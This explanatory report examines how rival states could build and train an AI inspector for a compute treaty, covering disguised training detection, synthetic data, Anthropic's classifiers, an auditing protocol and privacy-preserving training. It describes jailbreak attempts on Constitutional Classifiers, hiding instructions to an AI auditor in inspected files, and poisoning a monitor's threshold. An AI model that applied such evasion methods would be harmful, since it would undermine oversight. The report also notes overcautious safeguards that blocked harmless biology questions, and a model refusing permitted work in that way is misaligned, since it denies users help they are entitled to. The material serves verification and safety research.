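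Their measurements of how much the disguises slow a cheat down are more reassuring. In the examples they report, training slowed by 28% to 69%. With a 69% slowdown, a state would need more than three times as long or more than three times as many chips, and either would give the inspector more to look at.

The main weakness of staging is scale. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips in one machine, whereas A and B want to detect thousands of chips working together for months. The researchers expect large runs to remain distinctive because the chips must communicate so much, but they have not tested this. A and B could authorise one large run at a declared commercial site and record it together. The run would be expensive but reveal few secrets. Its records might still differ from those of a weapons laboratory with unusual equipment.

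Closer measurement also creates a secrecy problem. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals of this kind to recover the design and weights of AI models, so A would not want to hand over recordings of this quality from a sensitive site. Less detailed recordings might be enough. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, accuracy on undisguised work fell only from about 97% to 95%. They do not report the same check for disguised training, where the finer detail may matter more.

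### Rendering nuclear sites and equipment

Some treaties would need an inspector that works from pictures. In *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery*, Hoster, Al-Sayed and colleagues (2024) built an imaginary nuclear power plant in the game engine Unity for an exercise in which players try to verify a nuclear agreement. The program arranges reactors, cooling towers and other buildings in different layouts. The designers can choose the time of day, cloud cover and satellite angle, and show how busy the plant is by changing the number of cars and the amount of steam. An image-generating model then makes the rendered scene look more like a photograph. The model tended to remove the cars and steam, so the designers had to put them back.

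The pictures still have simplified streets, lopsided buildings and inconsistent shadows. Hoster and colleagues were more concerned that the pictures reflect what people already think a nuclear plant looks like. The designers modelled the buildings on real plants and used a photograph of one as a guide, and the image-generating model had learned from existing pictures. This would be a serious problem for an inspector, because a state hiding a facility has good reason to make it look different from what inspectors expect. Their work was for an exercise, and they did not train a detector on the pictures.

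Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States trained detectors on rendered pictures for use in nuclear safeguards. Their data set, Limbo, has a million computer-generated images of the containers that hold uranium hexafluoride, a compound used in making nuclear fuel. Gastelum, Shead and Marshall write in *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards* that they needed it because the IAEA keeps real safeguards data confidential, companies and governments have their own secrets to protect, and old files disappear or become unreadable. There are also no photographs of some technologies that inspectors might want to recognise, because nobody has built them yet.

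The team modeled the containers on published industry standards and placed them in photographs of real surroundings or in a virtual oil refinery. The program that draws each image also records what is in it, so every label is correct. A detector trained on 5,000 of these images was tested on 1,000 new ones. It found more than 85% of the images with containers in them, and more than 87% of its flags were correct.

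Comparable detectors did much worse on real photographs. They found only about half of the images with containers, and about 72% of their flags were wrong. The comparison is inexact because the first test used a larger type of container that the team later found easier to recognise, and the researchers did not try to maximise performance. But the results on real photographs are too poor for inspectors to rely on.

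The researchers examined the mistakes and found that the detectors had learned to flag almost anything cylindrical. The compliant examples had been empty backgrounds, so the detectors had not been trained to tell a uranium container from a beer keg or a propane tank. Some mistook people for containers. When the team added rendered kegs, tanks and drums as compliant examples, the share of flags that were correct rose from about 28% to 58%, but the detection rate fell from about 50% to 35%. A and B would face the same trade-off if they added lawful work that resembles a training run to their compliant examples.

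People, by contrast, often assume that the rendered pictures are real. Gastelum, Shead and Marshall argue in *But it Looks so Real!* that the models are at fault, because they rely on features that humans ignore. In one of their experiments with pictures of robot arms, they changed only the backgrounds, which were unrelated to the right answer, and accuracy on real photographs still fell. A and B therefore cannot judge a synthetic example by how convincing it looks to them. The models may be at fault, but a treaty inspector relying on them would make the same mistakes either way.

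The team found that more complex scenes, such as containers in rows, helped, but its 2023 poster, *Using Object Detection to Train Better Image Classifiers*, still concluded that models trained on synthetic images "perform worse than they should". The detectors in these experiments are now old, and newer image models may perform better, which would be worth testing before relying on either result.

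A less accurate detector can still be useful if people check its results. For an investigation of human rights abuses, Kermode, Akturk and colleagues trained a program to search online videos, using both rendered images of a tear-gas grenade and ordinary photographs (*Objects of violence*, 2020). The rendered images made the program learn faster and perform better. The researchers review its results from the most likely match down and stop when the matches are no longer good. A and B could not do this with a sealed inspector that reports only one word, because nobody outside would see the records it flagged.

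### The gap between simulated and real data

Machine-learning researchers call this loss of performance the simulation-to-reality gap. It arises because a detector also learns differences that exist only in the simulation. The gap's size varies between problems, and a developer can't measure it without some real data.

A small amount of real data can greatly improve a detector trained on simulations. *Sim-to-real supervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification* (2024) tested this with detectors that identify radioactive materials from their gamma spectra. A detector trained only on simulated spectra was 75% accurate on real ones, and a detector trained only on 64 real spectra was 80% accurate. A detector trained first on the simulations and then adjusted using the same 64 real spectra was 96% accurate. Identifying a known material is much easier than detecting a violation, but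 A and B have a hundred violation examples between them, so the result suggests they could use a simulator for most of the training and then correct the detector with a few dozen real records.

Those few dozen records would still be secret. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026) describes how to adapt a detector to unlabelled real spectra. This could spare A the work of labelling its records, but A would still have to supply them. Even in ordinary research like this, the researchers could not publish which materials were in their real data or how they had measured them, because the information was sensitive.

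A better simulator may not let the states avoid using real records, because somebody has to correct it against reality, and the people who can do that for weapons work in secret. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues note that unclassified publications rarely describe how the chain reaction develops during a very small test. They had to simplify, for instance by modelling only two starting shapes for the plutonium. A state that has carried out such tests could tell them where the simulation is wrong, but each correction would reveal something about its own experiments.

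The same thing could happen with computing records. Suppose the joint simulator assumes that chips in a training run reach 65°C, and A knows that special cooling keeps the chips in its weapons laboratory at 40°C. If A corrects the figure, B learns about the cooling. If A says nothing, the inspector trains on simulated chips that run 25 degrees hotter than the ones it will judge. A could instead train a generator on its secret records and share only the output, but the generated examples might reproduce parts of those records.

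Both sides train and test the inspector on the same simulator, so the inspector will score well even if the simulator is wrong. This makes errors in the simulator hard to notice. But A can privately run a copy of the inspector on its own genuine records and find out which of its real training runs the inspector misses. B cannot run this check on A's facilities. An honest mistake in the simulator would therefore help whichever side had something to hide.

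A second simulator, written separately, would give B a partial check. The 2026 study of radioactive materials treats spectra from two simulation programs as different enough that a detector trained on one needs adapting to the other. If an inspector trained on A and B's joint program failed on examples from B's own program, B would know that at least one of the programs needed checking. B would learn less from a success, because two programs can rely on the same public tables and the same mistaken assumptions. If B used an AI model to generate the examples, A might worry that they carried hidden traits from that model.

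### Testing on types the inspector has never seen

How developers split their examples between training and testing can make a weak inspector look strong. Suppose A and B stage fifty training runs with five disguises, ten runs for each. If they pick ten runs at random for the test, nearly every disguise in it will also have appeared in the training, so the score will show how well the inspector recognises disguises it was trained on. They will get a much better idea of how it handles a new disguise if they withhold all ten runs that use one disguise, train on the other forty, and repeat this for each disguise.

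A cyberattack detector can score much higher when its test records are picked at random than when they come from files withheld from training. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) reports that 45.8% of the records in a random test had a near-copy in the training data, usually from a few moments earlier or later in the same file. Withholding whole files lowered the detector's score by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the loss came from false alarms, as the detector labelled most natural disturbances as attacks.

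*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reports a similar drop for detectors of attacks on AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. The detectors are scored by the chance that they rank a random attack above a random harmless case, so guessing scores 0.5. A detector that could see only outward features of the agents' activity scored 0.898 on a random test but 0.640 when the test used entirely new tasks, because it had learned to recognise the tasks instead of the attacks. A detector that could read the content fell less, from 0.992 to 0.891. This is a problem for A and B, who would prefer to show the inspector outward measurements to protect their secrets.

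Researchers who build such detectors have started to report both kinds of score. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) treats the score on the random test as an upper limit and the score on withheld attack types as the one that matters in use. It also withholds harmless records from the machines where the withheld attacks took place, because a detector trained on those records could learn that everything from those machines is harmless. For the same reason, A and B should withhold a facility's compliant records when they withhold its violations.

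They should also make sure no type is too rare in the training data. In *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (2026), a study of attacks that hijack computers to mine cryptocurrency, the misses were concentrated in types of attack that were absent or rare in the training data. A disguise with two examples among fifty may be almost as hard for the inspector to detect as one with none.

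A test on withheld types is still easier than real use. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own test, which removes each of six attack types from training in turn but keeps the same network and measurement method. A new disguise in an unfamiliar weapons laboratory would change the type of violation and the setting at once. The states also have to decide what counts as a type. If two disguises rely on the same trick, withholding one while the inspector trains on the other proves very little.

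The number of types also limits what anyone can conclude. Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 recordings, but they have only twenty families from which to predict how the detector will do against a new disguise, and it scored below 90% on five of them. If the next disguise came from the same source as those twenty, the true chance that the detector would score below 90% on it could reasonably be anywhere between 9% and 49%. The actual risk may be higher, since a state that could test its disguises beforehand would use the one that worked best. A and B should therefore pay more attention to the inspector's worst result, 42.6%, than to its average of 92.2%.

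After the test, the developers can train a final inspector on every disguise in the collection, including those withheld for the test. They would then have no unfamiliar disguises left to test it on, unless one of the states had kept some back.

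## Can an inspector learn from written rules or from lawful activity alone?

A and B could also try using a written description of what the treaty forbids instead of recorded violations. A language model can turn the description into training examples. AI companies already generate examples from written rules to block dangerous conversations. A capable model can instead read the description at the start of each inspection. The developers can also teach the inspector only what permitted work looks like and have it flag everything else. The evidence on reading the rule during an inspection comes from an experiment in auditing software, and that on learning permitted work comes from research on monitoring AI computing.

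### A classifier for nuclear conversations

In 2025, Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear stockpile, built a classifier to detect conversations with Claude that might help someone develop a nuclear weapon. The NNSA could not share classified weapons information with Anthropic, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations.

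According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year in a secure environment probing Claude for dangerous answers. They then listed signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from ordinary talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it with Anthropic. Anthropic's staff used the list to build a classifier. They generated hundreds of prompts from examples the NNSA supplied, some concerning and some harmless, ran them through the classifier and sent the agency the results. The NNSA checked the results against the correct labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300.

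The classifier flagged 94.8% of the concerning prompts and none of the harmless ones, and it was right on 96.2% of all prompts. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were concerning. If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless prompts on average would still have about a 9% chance of flagging none of them.

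The prompts may not have been a proper held-out test set either. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used them to train the classifier as well as to test it. Anthropic's account mentions only testing and adjustment, but adjusting a classifier after each round also tends to inflate its next score on similar prompts.

When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real conversations, it wrongly flagged some people who were only discussing news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. Anthropic concluded that real conversations are often ambiguous in ways that are hard to reproduce in synthetic ones. There is less evidence about how the classifier handles real threats. It flagged the company's own testers, who did not know it was running, but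 they were deliberately typing alarming prompts.

The nuclear classifier from Anthropic and the NNSA is the best working example of what A and B want, since neither partner had to give up its secrets. But both partners wanted the classifier to catch nuclear conversations, so the NNSA had no reason to mislead Anthropic about what to look for. If A lists the signs of its own violations, B can't tell whether A left out the most telling ones because they are secret or because A plans to cheat.

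### Rules turned into training data

Anthropic uses written rules on a much larger scale in its main defence against chemical and biological misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, but explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is not. A language model trained without the usual refusals writes questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers multiply these examples by translating and paraphrasing them, adding known jailbreaks, and having a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones. They add a large pool of harmless text from contractors to reduce false alarms, then train a language model to tell harmful content from harmless content.

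Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that extracts detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject. In more than 3,000 hours, by the researchers' estimate, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. That version also refused many harmless requests. A later version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts kept out of its training, compared with 14% for the model alone, and added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals of ordinary traffic. But Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

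*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a second generation of classifiers that judges each answer together with the question that prompted it. A low-compute check of the model's internal activity screens every exchange, and only suspicious ones go to a classifier that uses more compute. According to Anthropic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real use. Testers made 198,000 attempts to break it over 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, a treaty system that screens millions of items a day would still wrongly flag 500 of every million harmless items.

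These are strong results, and nobody needed records from a real chemical weapons programme to get them. But the constitution contains little more than headings. The model that writes the examples supplies the chemistry, which it learned from its training text. The method should therefore work best for violations that are well described in public. If A and B asked the same model for a week of power readings from a disguised training run in a weapons laboratory, it would probably have to make up the numbers. A and B would do better with the simulated or staged signals described earlier.

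Broad rules also cause many false alarms. Anthropic released Fable 5, its most capable public model, in June 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking it "What is protein?" switched the user to a weaker model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first diverted almost all biology questions this way. Rules can't easily separate safe biology from dangerous biology because the same work can help make a cure or a weapon. Makers of a live vaccine, for example, have to grow the pathogen they want to stop.

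In August Anthropic reduced these switches by about 85% in its own tests, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* reports that staff spent several weeks rewriting the rules with expert advice, then retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful content. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic expects some false alarms to remain.

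A and B would find this kind of repair harder. Anthropic's users complained whenever the rule was too broad, and Anthropic could rewrite it without asking anyone. With a sealed inspector, the first complaint might come from a government that had just been falsely accused, and both states would have to agree to every change.

### A model that reads the rule during the inspection

A model that can write examples from a rule may also be able to apply the rule directly, with no special training. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) tests this on software, using a protocol in which a language model reads private files. The protocol uses three AI agents. The first acts for the party under inspection and provides access to its files. The second, an auditor, can list, search and read them. It runs in a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a computer that can prove which program it runs and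 hides the data from the machine's owner. The third, a verifier, acts for the inspecting party. It breaks a broad question, such as whether a program does what its published description claims, into narrow ones, and the auditor may answer each only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

The fixed answers limit how much the inspecting party can learn. A choice among four answers carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, so a session of *K* questions reveals at most

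*K* · log₂ 4 = 2*K* bits

Rowstron's suggested budget of 40 questions limits B to 80 bits. This is too little to copy a 256-bit encryption key, let alone a model's weights, but enough for many other secrets. If B knew that a building held no more than 8,192 chips, it could find the exact number with thirteen yes-or-no questions by halving the range each time. If the budget were renewed every week, B could collect up to 4,160 bits a year. Rowstron suggests the inspected party could approve each question beforehand, and A would surely insist on this.

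Rowstron tried the system on the published code for 21 computer-science papers. Given the correct paper, it reported that 18 codebases implemented what the paper described, two did so partly and one did not. Rowstron checked the unexpected answers, and they seemed correct. To make violations, he then paired each codebase with a wrong paper picked at random from the same set, and the system rejected all 21 pairs. A total budget of 40 questions per audit would have cut short seven of the 21 audits with the correct paper, the longest of which took 54.

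A random mismatch is about the easiest violation to catch. For A and B, it would be like testing the inspector on a building that is supposed to forecast the weather but mines cryptocurrency instead. A careful cheat would change a small part of a program that otherwise did what it should. Rowstron's one example of such a small mismatch was accidental. An early draft of his paper described limits on the number of questions before he had programmed those limits, and the system reported that they were missing.

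The system's answers to vaguer questions were less stable. Rowstron also asked whether each codebase was complete, whether an average programmer would consider it production quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. None of these questions depends on the paper, yet 18 of the 63 answers changed between the run with the correct papers and the run with the wrong ones. That is 29%, although Rowstron describes it as less than 20%. A treaty that relied on a phrase like "mainly for military purposes" would probably have the same problem, and both states would soon lose confidence in an inspector that gave different verdicts on the same file.

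The prototype also didn't provide the privacy that the design is meant to provide. Rowstron only emulated the enclave, and a remote Google model read the code. A small model could run entirely inside an enclave, but he found that the leading models perform significantly better. He expects newer chips to let those run in enclaves too. Enclaves also have weaknesses, which affect proposals for joint training as well.

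A could also hide instructions to the auditor in its files. Rowstron accepts that he cannot prevent this and relies on a signed record of everything the auditor read, which would be evidence of the trick in a lawsuit. However, the inspected party holds the key to the detailed record. A court can order a company to hand over such a key, but no court could easily make A or B do so.

Even a general model has to be tested on violations, and A and B would need a way to fix any weaknesses the tests revealed. Sharma and colleagues began with classifiers that simply followed written instructions, but they prefer trained ones, partly because training lets them correct weaknesses systematically. Those corrections require examples of the classifier's mistakes.

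### Learning only permitted work

A state could in principle list everything it allows a chip to do, whereas a cheat can always invent another disguise. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a detector built on this idea, which Scher and Thiergart had proposed. Like Gargiulo and Kulp, Kimpson clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. In his scenario, the operator declares that the chip will only read users' prompts, generate replies or sit idle. The inspector records the current during each activity, and the detector later flags any current that looks different.

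The detector, an isolation forest, repeatedly divides the recordings at random. Unusual five-second windows of current take fewer divisions to separate from the rest, so they get higher scores. Kimpson then set the threshold so that 5% of the windows in a second set of permitted recordings would score above it.

Kimpson built the detector without any examples of training, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. For continuous monitoring, he raised an alarm only when the detector flagged three of five successive windows. This rule caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary replies, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

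These figures come from one chip and a small model. The tests did not include the disguise that caused the most trouble in the two earlier studies of AI chips, and Kimpson did not adapt the disguises to beat his detector. The chip was also idle for all but half an hour of the 8.8 hours, which makes the false-alarm figure less impressive. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 150,000 a week in a building with 8,000 chips.

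An alarm means only that the chip did something its operator had not declared. During harmless but undeclared calculations, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time, and the calculations scored about the same as hidden training. The detector also flagged a run that performed the steps of training but discarded every change to the model. Kimpson compares an alarm to what the IAEA calls an anomaly, which inspectors have to investigate but which may have an innocent explanation.

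A treaty could ban all undeclared work, so that anything unusual would break a rule. This might suit a commercial data centre that answers users' questions all day. A weapons laboratory would find this much harder to accept, because its scientists would have to declare each new kind of calculation and let inspectors record it first. If the laboratory suddenly asked inspectors to record five new kinds, B would learn that the laboratory's work had changed.

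The method therefore puts secrets about permitted work at risk, rather than secrets about forbidden work. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the detector flagged all of it. When he used only a few minutes of recordings from one day, the detector flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. So the inspectors would have to visit each of A's five sensitive facilities several times and record everything it does. With an ordinary classifier, A could withhold examples of its most secret lawful work and accept the risk of more false alarms, but with this method any work that A withheld would set off the alarm whenever it ran.

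A classifier would not necessarily avoid this. When Kimpson trained one on examples of training and permitted work from the same chip, it did nearly as well as his detector and raised no alarms during the undeclared harmless calculations. But he also tried two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp, which had been trained on other recordings. One labelled every window of prompt-reading as training, and the other completely missed the hardest of his disguises. Gargiulo and Kulp's own tests had suggested that their method works well on unfamiliar AI models, so the concern here is permitted work that a classifier has not seen.

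A could also spoil the recordings by training a model while the inspectors made them. Kimpson added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 windows of permitted work in the set that determines the threshold. The threshold rose so far that the detector stopped flagging his hardest disguise. The detector also flagged less permitted work, so the inspectors would have seen nothing wrong. Careless recording did similar damage. The detector missed all 188 bursts of hidden training when it had learned only from the generation of replies but the threshold set also included an idle chip.

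His remedy is to run known training on the chip and see whether the detector flags it. This would expose the careless recording, because that detector flagged only 0.17% of undisguised training. It would not expose the ninety seconds of sabotage, because that detector still caught more than 99% of undisguised training while missing the disguised kind. Only a test close to the violation would reveal that fault. A and B could therefore build this kind of inspector without any violation examples, but they would need good ones to test whether it worked.

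### What a written rule leaves out

Some violations are easy to put into words. A ban on using thousands of chips for several months to train one model contains no secrets, and engineers at many companies know what such a run looks like. Rules are much harder to write when specialists recognise a violation from experience, using tacit knowledge that they can't fully state. For example, a weapons designer might notice that a series of innocent-looking questions follows the order in which her team once solved a problem. If she managed to explain why the order mattered, the explanation could itself be a secret.

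The NNSA's list could include only the signs that the agency was willing to share. Its experts may have passed on some of their unwritten knowledge by checking the labels on Anthropic's prompts. Between rivals, though, such labels could leak secrets. A set of 300 yes-or-no labels carries at most 300 bits, but whoever writes the examples can design them to reveal a particular fact. Suppose B makes up a series of records that differ only in how often the chips exchange data, and asks A's experts which ones look like violations. B could learn something about how A trains its secret models from the point at which the experts' answers change.

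More detailed examples might make up for a vague rule, but secrecy laws can restrict them. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The US government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. A language model that wrote accurate enough examples of nuclear violations might also create classified material, even if nobody had given it a secret. A's own laws might then prevent it from sharing the most instructive examples with B. But Phillips got far enough with public sources to worry his government, so a model that knows the open literature may need fewer secrets than officials assume.

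Most expertise about large training runs is commercial, so A and B could probably rely on written rules for documents and on declared activity for the commercial data centres. For the ten sensitive facilities, the list of permitted work is secret, and the states would still want some genuine records from inside. They would need a way to train on those records without handing them over.

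## Can rivals train one model without showing each other their data?

A and B could exchange calculations made from their records instead of the records themselves. In federated learning, each party trains a copy of the model on its own records and shares only the resulting model changes. Cryptography can hide those changes too. Alternatively, a sealed computer could train on both states' records without revealing either state's records to the other. The evidence on federated learning and cryptography comes from machine-learning and computer-security research. The designs for sealed computers come from proposals for monitoring AI computing, and no rival states are known to have built one.

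### Federated averaging

Researchers at Google developed federated learning so that phones could improve a shared model without uploading their owners' photos and messages. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave the standard algorithm, called federated averaging. A and B would use it like this:

1. A server sends both states a model with the same starting weights, *w*.
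2. Each state divides its records into small batches. For each batch *b* it calculates the gradient, which shows how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error: *w* ← *w* − *η*∇ℓ(*w*; *b*), where ℓ is the error and *η* sets the size of the step.
3. After an agreed number of passes through its records, each state sends its new weights, *w*_A or *w*_B, to the server.
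4. The server averages them in proportion to the number of records: *w*_new = (*n*_A/*n*)*w*_A + (*n*_B/*n*)*w*_B, where *n* is the total.
5. The server sends the average back to both states, and they repeat the process from step 2.

Whether averaging two models gives a better one can depend on the weights they started from. McMahan and colleagues trained two models to recognise handwritten digits, each on a different set of 600 images. When both models had started from the same weights, their average made smaller errors on the full collection of images than either model alone. The average was a bad model when they had started from different random weights.

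McMahan and colleagues also found that letting each participant train for longer between exchanges cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. They wanted to save phones' bandwidth, but fewer rounds would also give A and B fewer of each other's updates to study. There is a limit, because if the states trained separately and averaged their models only once, the result could in the worst case be no better than a model trained by one of them alone.

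The formula in step 4 gives more influence to whichever rival has more records. B can't see A's records and would have to trust A's count, so two rivals would probably agree on equal shares in advance.

### What an update reveals

An update is the difference between the weights a state receives and the weights it sends back. McMahan and colleagues point out that an update can't contain more information than the records behind it and usually contains much less. But they give an example of a serious leak, in which a model has a separate weight for every word and the weights that change show exactly which words the user typed.

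Measurements can leak in a similar way. Suppose the inspector multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a score. A trains it on a single record with a power reading of 650 watts and a temperature of 40°C. The correct label is 1 but the inspector gives 0.3, an error of −0.7. With the usual error function, the gradient is −0.7 × 650 = −455 for the power weight, −0.7 × 40 = −28 for the temperature weight and −0.7 for the constant. Anyone who has these three numbers can divide the first two by the third to recover 650 and 40.

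A real update mixes many records and passes through many layers of weights, so simple division no longer works. Attackers instead search for records that would have produced the update they observed. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) says these attacks usually assume the attacker can intercept a participant's updates and knows the whole model. B would know the whole model because it is training it too. The same paper says the best recent attacks on text recover the original data almost perfectly.

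One of these attacks, DAGER, can exactly reconstruct entire batches of text, according to *SOMP* (2026). It fails when an update covers too much text for the size of the model, so updates that combine several participants' data seemed protected. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that works on updates covering up to four times as much text as that limit. An ordinary participant who received only the combined update recovered up to 80.2% of the others' sentences word for word, and every sentence the attack reported was genuine.

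Their attack assumes that each participant sends one raw gradient per round. Federated averaging normally involves many training steps between exchanges, which may make the records harder to recover. But A would be unwise to rely on this. *TIGER* (2026) warns that people may underestimate the danger because existing attacks fail in some settings. B would also still have A's updates if somebody later invented a better attack.

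These attacks recovered text, whereas A's records are mostly numbers, which probably makes A's position worse. Shrikanth and colleagues explain that text is harder to recover than images because an attacker can gradually adjust a pixel towards the right value, but a word is either right or wrong. Chip measurements are more like pixels. B also doesn't need an exact copy, since a power reading that is wrong by 2% would still show how hard A's chips were working.

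### Adding up updates in secret

Secure aggregation hides each participant's update from the server and reveals only the total. In a common version, described in *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues, 2025), every pair of participants agrees on a secret random number. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the random numbers cancel when the server adds up the updates.

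Suppose A, B and a neutral state C have updates of 5, 8 and 2 for some weight. A and B share the secret number 40, A and C share 17, and B and C share 23. The three states send:

- A: 5 + 40 + 17 = 62
- B: 8 − 40 + 23 = −9
- C: 2 − 17 − 23 = −38

The server adds these three numbers and gets 15, the sum of the true updates. It can't work out any single update from them. In practice, the participants use a different random number for every weight in every round.

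The method gives A no protection from B if they are the only participants. The total would be 5 + 8 = 13, and B knows that its own update was 8, so it subtracts and gets A's 5. In terms of the averaged weights, with equal shares, B calculates

*w*_A = 2*w*_new − *w*_B

and has exactly what A sent to the server. Better cryptography can't fix this. B learns A's update from the correct answer and its own input, so any method that gives B the combined model after each round has the same flaw. And in federated averaging B must have the combined model, because it needs it to start the next round.

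Neutral participants help somewhat. If a neutral participant C takes part, B can subtract its own 8 from the total of 15, but that leaves 7, the sum of A's and C's updates. The protection disappears if C secretly tells B its number. It also weakens if C trains on published data, because B could do the same training and estimate C's update. So C needs secret records and a good reason not to help B. Even several honest neutral states might not be enough, since Shrikanth and colleagues recovered sentences from updates that mixed several participants' data.

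The neutral states' data also has to be useful. Their companies could supply records of large commercial training runs, but these would teach the inspector little about A's weapons laboratories. If A and B added many such records just to hide their own, the model might reveal less about their data but be worse at detecting violations.

Bottoni and colleagues warn that a dishonest server could ignore some participants, plant a backdoor or alter the weights to make private data easier to extract. In their scheme, each participant attaches a kind of digital signature to its update, and the signatures can be combined to show that the server added up the updates correctly. They tested it on models with millions of weights. Somebody trustworthy must set up the cryptography but isn't needed afterwards. The scheme checks only the server's addition, so A could still submit a poisoned update, and the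 masking would make this harder for B to notice.

### Training on encrypted records

To avoid the subtraction problem, A and B need to keep every intermediate version of the model hidden from both of them. Secure multiparty computation can do this by splitting each number into random pieces. Suppose A's power reading is 650 and B's is 600, and they do all their arithmetic on the last four digits. A splits 650 into 4,218 and 6,432, which add up to 10,650, or 650 when only the last four digits count. B splits 600 into 9,150 and 1,450. Each state keeps one piece of each number:

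- A holds 4,218 and 9,150, and adds them to get 3,368.
- B holds 6,432 and 1,450, and adds them to get 7,882.

The two results add up to 11,250, or 1,250 without the leading 1, which is the correct sum. Neither state learned anything from the piece it received, because each piece alone is a random number. The states can also leave this sum in pieces and keep calculating with it, and could train the whole inspector this way without either of them ever holding a readable copy.

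Addition is easy because each state can do it alone. Multiplication requires the two computers to exchange messages or use special random numbers prepared beforehand, and training a model involves a huge number of multiplications. Operations such as exponentials and comparisons take even more work.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers, producing an encrypted answer that only the holder of the key can read. A and B could split the key so that neither could decrypt anything alone. Homomorphic encryption usually needs less communication than multiparty computation but much more calculation. Bottoni and colleagues note that even federated learning schemes that combine the two methods have long running times, reduced accuracy and incomplete privacy.

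Rivals can train a small model together without showing each other their data. In *Secure Quantized Training for Deep Learning* (2022), Keller and Sun used multiparty computation to train a small image model to recognise handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. This took 3.5 hours, whereas an ordinary computer can train such a model in minutes. Training requires far more computing when the participants may cheat or when most of them could be dishonest. Two rivals on their own face this problem because neither can rely on anyone else to be honest. Including a trustworthy neutral state would save them a lot of computing.

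Language models are much harder. Dong and colleagues reported in *PUMA* (2023) that three parties needed about five minutes to produce one token, roughly a word, from a language model with seven billion weights. Faster systems have appeared since, but the five minutes was for using a finished model. Training one would mean processing many thousands of tokens, calculating how to change billions of weights, and repeating these steps many times.

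Whether encrypted training is practical therefore depends on what kind of inspector A and B want. If encryption made training a thousand times slower, a small classifier for chip measurements that normally trains in one minute would take about seventeen hours, which two governments could easily accept. Adapting a language model to read documents, if it normally takes a day, would take nearly three years. The most sensitive records in this example are chip measurements, and researchers' detectors for such data are often small. The states might therefore encrypt the training of the chip inspector and rely on written rules for the one that reads documents.

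### Secure enclaves

Secure enclaves, which Rowstron's auditing protocol relies on, are much faster because they work on ordinary, unencrypted numbers. The chip encrypts data before sending it to memory. To prove which program is running, it measures the program and signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer can vouch for. A and B would agree on a training program, check the signed measurement to confirm that the enclave was running only that program, and then send their records over encrypted connections. The enclave would train the inspector on all the records together, so there would be no updates for either state to study.

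The arrangement depends on the key staying secret and on the chip working as described. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial manufacturers to resist foreign governments, let alone the manufacturers' own. He cites research in which a change to a chip's chemical make-up created a flaw that is nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. If the enclave used an American chip, for example, China would have to believe that the US government had never persuaded the manufacturer to weaken it.

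The owner of the machine may also be able to break in. *Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker with physical access to a server could defeat the enclave protections of both Intel and AMD processors using a device that cost about $50. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted secret keys from newer Intel and AMD systems with less than $1,000 of equipment. They could also use such keys to make an AI workload appear to be running under Nvidia's protection when it was not.

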